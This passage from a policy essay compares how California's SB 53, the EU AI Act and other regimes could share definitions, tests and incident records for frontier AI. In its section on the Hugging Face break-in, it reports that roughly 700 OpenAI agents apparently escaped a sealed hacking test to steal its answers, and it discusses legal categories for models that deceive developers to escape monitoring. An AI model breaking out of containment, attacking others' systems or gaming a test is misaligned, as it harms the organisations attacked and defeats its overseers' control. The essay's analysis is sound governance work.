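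The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to what Amodei and Altman have asked for. Government evaluators would work inside the companies, and officials could make developers set limits on how fast their models' abilities grow and keep to them. A company that released a model in defiance of the regulator would be breaking the law, and it would also be liable for unintended harm its models did to others. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months, and until then developers would still be relying on one another's promises.

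## Making the rules of different countries fit together

Developers usually release a model in many countries at once, but each country's law applies only within its borders. If officials in Sacramento, Brussels and London all want to know whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the developer can run three sets of tests and write three reports, or the officials can find a way to use the same evidence. Sharing evidence would save money and the time of the few people who know how to run such tests. It would also help officials learn about dangers that their colleagues abroad have already found.

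Countries can keep their own rules and still make them fit together if they agree on terms and basic concepts. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) explains that mutual recognition goes further because it requires countries to coordinate their official procedures.

### Six steps, from shared words to mutual recognition

The easiest step is to agree on what words mean. California, New York and Illinois all require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", and LawAI, a legal research group, notes that their laws define the term identically. But New York gives developers 72 hours to report, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, while California normally allows 15 days. The European Union uses another term, "serious incident", and defines it differently.

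When definitions differ, officials can draw up a crosswalk, a table showing which requirement in one framework corresponds to which in another. According to Chin and colleagues, Singapore has crosswalks from AI Verify, its testing framework, to the risk management framework of the American standards agency NIST and to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. A company that has documented its work for one of these can reuse much of it for the others.

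All three of those frameworks are voluntary. For binding laws, *Closing the Gaps in AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) found no official crosswalk between American states and other countries. Companies have to write their own, as OpenAI did when it addressed California's law and the EU code in one document.

Ten authorities would need 45 crosswalk tables (10 × 9 ÷ 2) to map their rules directly onto each other's, but only ten to map them all onto one international standard. However, a crosswalk shows only that two rules cover the same subject, and one might require a week of testing while the other requires an afternoon.

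A common test specification deals with that problem by fixing details such as the questions, the tools the model may use and the number of attempts it gets. These details can greatly change the result. A model with a 20% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt has a 67% chance of solving it at least once in five. A laboratory that allows one attempt could therefore correctly report that the model usually fails, while a laboratory that allows five could correctly report that it usually succeeds.

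The nearest AI example is shared software. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes open-source tools for running evaluations and a playbook for organisations that want to build their own testing platform. Two institutes with the same tools can repeat each other's tests exactly. But they still have to agree on which tests matter and what score counts as dangerous, and no such agreement on frontier models is legally binding in two jurisdictions yet.

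Officials also need to trust whoever ran the test, so a further step is to agree on evaluators' qualifications. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for organisations that audit companies' management procedures and certify them against ISO/IEC 42001. People who test frontier models for dangerous abilities have no internationally agreed qualification, although the developers' planned Standards Authority is meant to certify auditors.

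Joint testing requires institutes to share methods and sensitive results as they work. The British and American institutes did this in late 2024, when they together tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1. They did so before anyone had agreed on qualifications, which suggests that governments can take the steps out of order if their experts already trust one another.

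Mutual recognition is the hardest step, because an authority that accepts another's assessment in place of its own also accepts the other's mistakes. No mutual recognition agreement exists for frontier models, but Chin and colleagues report that South Korea and its partners are exploring one for AI audits and certifications. California's law has a one-way version. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, the state can accept a federal standard for reporting incidents, and a developer that complies with it would no longer have to report to the state.

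### Four countries compared

Countries with very different legal systems can already share some technical evidence. Chin and colleagues compared how China, South Korea, Singapore and the United Kingdom regulate self-driving vehicles, education and cross-border data transfers. China relies heavily on binding national laws, while Singapore prefers voluntary frameworks. South Korea has a general AI law and many guidelines, and the United Kingdom leaves most decisions to each industry's regulators.

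All four governments say they want AI to be safe, accountable and transparent. Chin and colleagues treat this as a foundation for cooperation but warn that even words such as "privacy" and "security" have no universally accepted definition.

The four countries' rules fit together best for vehicles. A United Nations body, the Economic Commission for Europe, writes vehicle regulations that many countries adopt. Britain and South Korea apply its rule on automated lane-keeping, and China's main standard for the safety of vehicle electronics is equivalent to the international standard. Manufacturers can therefore reuse much of their technical work.

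The countries disagree more about who pays after a crash. China presumes that the operator is liable. In Singapore, the victim generally has to show that somebody was negligent. South Korea holds the operator primarily responsible but allows claims against the manufacturer or software provider if a defect contributed. Britain shifts liability to the manufacturer or the company running the system when the vehicle is driving itself. An accepted safety test does not settle who should pay, because that depends on what each country considers fair.

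Data protection is one area where governments already recognise each other's rules. Britain has formally accepted the protections of the EU, Japan, South Korea and Canada as adequate, so companies can send personal data there more easily. But few countries have such arrangements.

Chin and colleagues also describe what gets in the way:

- Ethical principles are mostly voluntary, so they may have little effect when they conflict with commercial or political interests.
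- Regional blocs and self-selected groups such as the G7 wrote most of the benchmarks that the four countries follow. Poorer countries had little say in them.
- Competition between governments has reduced trust, which obstructs work on frontier AI in particular.
- At least twelve organisations are writing AI standards. Their work overlaps and their terms are inconsistent, which is hardest on small companies.
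- National testing schemes such as AI Verify concentrate on finished applications and can miss dangers in the underlying model.
- Standards say little about rare catastrophes, such as a loss of control over AI or its use to make biological weapons.

The last two barriers limit what we can learn from the study about frontier models. Engineers have tested cars for decades and broadly agree on what a safe brake does, but nobody has comparable experience of testing whether a model will deceive its developer. The study also mainly compares official frameworks, which is weaker evidence than a case of one country's regulator relying on another's report. SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, funded the study, and researchers described their own countries' systems, so its favourable descriptions of those systems may be biased.

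### What California and the EU ask of a developer

California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act are a harder case, because they deal directly with frontier models and apply to many of the same companies. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), a review of SB 53 that the Carnegie Endowment published in November, describes the law as a response to a dilemma: governments that act too early may get stuck with bad rules, and those that wait may leave people unprotected. California therefore lets companies design their own safety practices but makes them disclose evidence that the government can check and use for later laws.

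Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* and Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) set out what developers must publish. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* gives the reporting deadlines. In the EU, the AI Act states the duties, and a voluntary code of practice explains one way to meet them for models that may pose a systemic risk.

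| | California's SB 53 | The EU's AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers publish one and review it every year | Developers that sign the code write one and give it to the European Commission's AI Office |
| Tests | Large developers publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results and any outside involvement | Developers must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave; signatories send the AI Office a detailed report |
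| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | "Without undue delay" under the Act; 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |

The EU and California both require a framework, tests and incident reports, so a developer can base its two sets of documents on the same work. SB 53 also makes developers explain how they use national and international standards. If the EU and California referred to the same standard, a company could show compliance with it once for both. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises the law for building on existing standards.

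The main difference is who can read the evidence. Anyone, including a foreign regulator, can read what SB 53 makes a company publish, but the published version leaves out secrets. The AI Office receives more detail, which it cannot freely pass to California. California also collects some information that is not made public. Large developers must send its Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule.

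A European official who reads a Californian safety framework cannot assume that anybody has checked it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California's law has no systematic way to verify whether companies keep their commitments, so the state would have to rely on press reports, tips from employees and the attorney general's suspicions. Ziosi and colleagues call the law a critical first step, but they too want California to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

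### One break-in under two laws

The break-in at Hugging Face shows how much the duty to report an incident depends on legal definitions. About 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack, apparently to steal the answers to a hacking test, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. On 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

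The law recognises four sorts of critical safety incident, and three of them require actual harm:

1. Somebody gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.
3. A developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury.
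4. A model deceives its developer in order to escape the developer's controls or monitoring.

Under these definitions, if a thief copied the weights of the world's most capable model, its developer would have nothing to report in the first category until somebody got hurt. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, amendments to the law narrowed some categories to incidents that actually cause harm.

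Only the fourth category might cover the break-in. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and it must show that the risk of a catastrophe has materially increased. The break-in might meet the first condition, because OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, which is not necessarily a test of whether they deceive their developer. But somebody would still have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI rather than merely escaped, and that the risk had materially increased. LawAI thinks the break-in might meet one or more of the conditions, but is much less sure that it meets them all. Snow's answer is therefore the state's reading of the law, and a court could disagree. The same doubt exists in New York and Illinois, which copied the definition.

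In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, had first proposed a broader bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. Wiener now says the veto was a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

Different rules apply to the same break-in in the EU. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 73 Serious Incident Reporting* lists what counts as serious: death or grave damage to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights, and serious damage to property or the environment. The break-in would fit this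 list only if the damage to Hugging Face's systems was serious enough, or if those systems counted as critical infrastructure.

The code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, is clearer because it mentions serious cybersecurity breaches and gives developers five days to make a first report. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that the break-in was reportable under the Act and notes that OpenAI told the AI Office, but warns that future incidents may not be reportable.

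OpenAI could argue that the Act's exemption for research and testing before a model goes on the market covered the whole episode. The exemption exists so that scientists can experiment without filling in forms, and a sealed test seems to be the kind of work it protects. If the Commission replied that the test had reached the real world, OpenAI could say that this was unintended. Its argument would be weaker for any model involved that was already on the market.

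If the exemption does apply, a developer's duty to report a break-in depends on whether the model has gone on sale, which has little to do with how much harm the break-in did. An unreleased model may be more dangerous than a released one, because its developer has had less time to add safeguards. This is a good argument for changing the law, but it doesn't settle what the current law means.

The AI Office has not conceded that such incidents fall outside its authority. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. It had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Lawyers disagreed about whether the Act applied (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). On 6 December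 the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, and it could open formal investigations that month (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

### A record that several authorities could use

Authorities could disagree about all of this and still use the same incident record, as long as it contained facts rather than legal conclusions. For example, a developer could report whether anyone was hurt and whether the model was on sale, and each authority could apply its own law to the answers. If the developer reported only that no "critical safety incident" had occurred, European officials would not have the facts they need to apply theirs.

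A report under SB 53 contains too little to serve as a common record. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), the report must give the nature and date of the incident and say whether it was associated with the use of a frontier model. A report under the EU code should cover much more, including the chain of events, the harm, the cause and the developer's response. The table shows what a common record of the Hugging Face break-in would need.

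| What to record | In this case | Why authorities need it |
|---|---|---|
| Dates and places | When the attack began, when OpenAI found out, and where the affected servers were | To apply deadlines and decide who is responsible |
| Model | The exact versions, and whether any was on sale | To decide whether the EU's research exemption might apply |
| Setting | A hacking test that was meant to be sealed, the instructions, and which safeguards were off | To help other developers look for the same fault |
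| Behaviour | How the agents escaped, what they attacked, and whether they deceived OpenAI | To apply California's category for deception |
| Harm | Injuries, the systems and data affected, and the cost of repairs | To apply the EU's definition and California's other categories |
| Cause and repair | What went wrong, what OpenAI changed, and whether the danger continues | To decide whether to act and whom to warn |
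| Certainty and secrecy | Which facts OpenAI has confirmed, and which parts the recipient may pass on | To avoid spreading errors, or details that could help attackers |

*AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws* (2026) proposes something similar for risks in general. Standards bodies would define a small set of information in a machine-readable format, which each country could reuse while enforcing its own laws. Governments could encourage companies to adopt the format by preferring to buy AI systems from those that use it.

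Developers would also need legal protection in every country that received the record. The European Commission says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, but the Commission's statement does not bind an American court. A company that expected its European report to be used in an American lawsuit would have its lawyers remove as much from it as they could.

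The record also has to reach the people who need it. SB 53 allows California to share incident reports with its legislature and governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. Davis Wright Tremaine's list of recipients does not include foreign regulators. California will publish a yearly summary without names, but that could arrive too late to stop a similar attack. The simplest solution is for developers to send the same record to every authority entitled to it. Otherwise, California could change its law so that it can share reports with trusted regulators abroad.

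More governments could now use such a record. In July 2025, only China and the EU required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Three American states have since passed laws requiring them, and Australia plans to do the same. China's early start matters because faults in its open-weight models can affect users everywhere.

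### Who writes the common rules

Formal standards organisations traditionally settle such details. ISO and IEC, the two main international ones, bring together national standards bodies and publish documents that governments can write into law. The European Commission has asked two regional organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for the AI Act. Once the EU formally adopts such a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers.

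Faveri and colleagues cite a collection of more than 1,400 standards related to AI. But Chin and colleagues find that few deal with catastrophic dangers, and formal standards bodies work slowly because they need broad agreement. A test for a particular model's hacking skills could be out of date before these bodies approved it. They are probably better suited to things that change less, such as the contents of an incident record or the qualifications of an evaluator.

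Government institutes can move faster. In May 2024, ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration, which called for a network of AI safety institutes whose technical work would fit together (Tech Policy Press' *Interoperability in AI Governance*, 2024). Later that year, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the network's first joint test, on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They found that small differences in method could change the results. This is strong evidence that common definitions are not enough. Later exercises tested models in several languages and examined AI agents.

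Institutes could download Llama, so each could run its own copy. Joint tests of a closed model require the developer's permission and sometimes a government's, as British testers found in 2026 when the White House intervened.

China is the most obvious country missing from the network. IAPS's *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* suggests admitting Chinese researchers or university centres as observers if governments do not want to admit the Chinese state. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) considers different groups for different standards, such as the Seoul signatories alone, or the United States and other signatories together with China. Allies can share secret test results more easily, but a standard for releasing weights would achieve little without China. A standard for preventing accidents might interest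 both sides and reveal no secrets.

The British institute is trying to turn what developers have learned into standards. On 12 October 2026 AISI published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which gives its view of the challenges facing developers. Because the institute can see how several companies work, it can notice when one has solved a problem that the others still have, but it cannot make anyone adopt the solution. Governments have also expressed support for working together, most recently in a joint statement by 21 countries and the EU in September 2026, but such statements do not oblige any authority to accept another's tests.

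### Many linked bodies or one agency

*Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025), published by the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, defends this scattered arrangement. It argues that AI changes too quickly, and raises too many different problems, for one organisation to govern it. Several bodies can try different approaches at once, and if one fails or becomes deadlocked, the others carry on. Close allies can cooperate deeply on security while a larger group works on matters where countries have less in common.

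Kerry and colleagues take the internet as their model. It has no central government, and a loose collection of organisations wrote the technical rules that let its networks communicate, with limited government involvement. Kerry and colleagues admit that the internet is also a warning, because engineers had to add security and privacy later. AI policy also involves more political choices than passing data between computers does.

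Supporters of a single agency usually cite the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model. UN secretary-general António Guterres and OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever have called for a similar body for AI. Chin and colleagues want countries to negotiate a multilateral system with its own institution. They argue that bilateral agreements take a lot of coordination and that many of these agreements are poorly equipped to settle disputes about AI and data. A single body could also give poorer countries a seat, whereas the G7 and similar groups choose their own members.

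A treaty could take years to negotiate, and a global agency would need the cooperation of both the United States and China. It might also set rules for today's technology that would be hard to change. But Kerry and colleagues wrote in February 2025, before AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. The case for an authority that can act quickly across borders has since become stronger.

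The better arrangement depends on what countries want to do together. Linked bodies work well for sharing warnings and test methods. If nine countries share incident reports, they benefit even if a tenth stays out. But if the nine agree to hold back dangerous models, the tenth could use the delay to take the lead, and the others might then abandon the agreement. To hold back models together, countries would need a treaty with inspections and consequences for breaking it. They can start exchanging records now and decide later whether to create an agency.

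### Will common rules be weak ones?

Safety advocates worry that common rules will settle at the weakest level anyone will accept. If every member of a group has to agree, the most reluctant one can insist on a lower standard. Large companies may also have the most staff to send to meetings, so *AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws* recommends transparency, balanced participation and help for countries with fewer resources.

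SB 53 partly supports this worry. Its shared definition made things simpler for developers in three states, but it also left all three with the same gap. If New York had chosen a broader definition, it might have received a report about Hugging Face that California did not.

A weak common rule is most harmful when it replaces stronger ones. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would override state law on only three functions, whereas an earlier bill contained a general override. If the federal rules on those functions were weaker than a state's, people in that state would lose protection. A common minimum that let states set stricter rules would avoid this.

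Mutual recognition carries a similar risk. Suppose one country's examiners miss 10% of dangerous models and another's miss 50%. If each country must accept the other's approval, a developer with something to hide will go to the second country, and people in both countries will depend on its examiners. Countries can avoid this by sharing their evidence without promising to accept each other's conclusions. The first country can then read the second's test results, repeat any tests it doubts, and still refuse to approve the model.

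Common rules can also raise standards. A company operating in both California and Europe may find it easier to prepare one detailed incident report than two different ones, and it would then have the European version ready if California asked for it. This is more likely with documents than with safeguards, which a company can switch on in one country and off in another. Voluntary promises have weaker effects. Twenty companies promised at or after the Seoul summit to publish safety policies for frontier AI, and by December 2025 METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve that had published one.

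SB 53 has a sensible safeguard against settling for the weakest rules. California may accept a federal reporting standard instead of its own only if it is substantially equivalent or stricter. Other countries could use the same condition for recognising one another's rules, although somebody would have to decide what counts as equivalent. A 72-hour deadline is clearly stricter than a 15-day one, but it is harder to compare a law that covers more incidents with one that requires better evidence about each.
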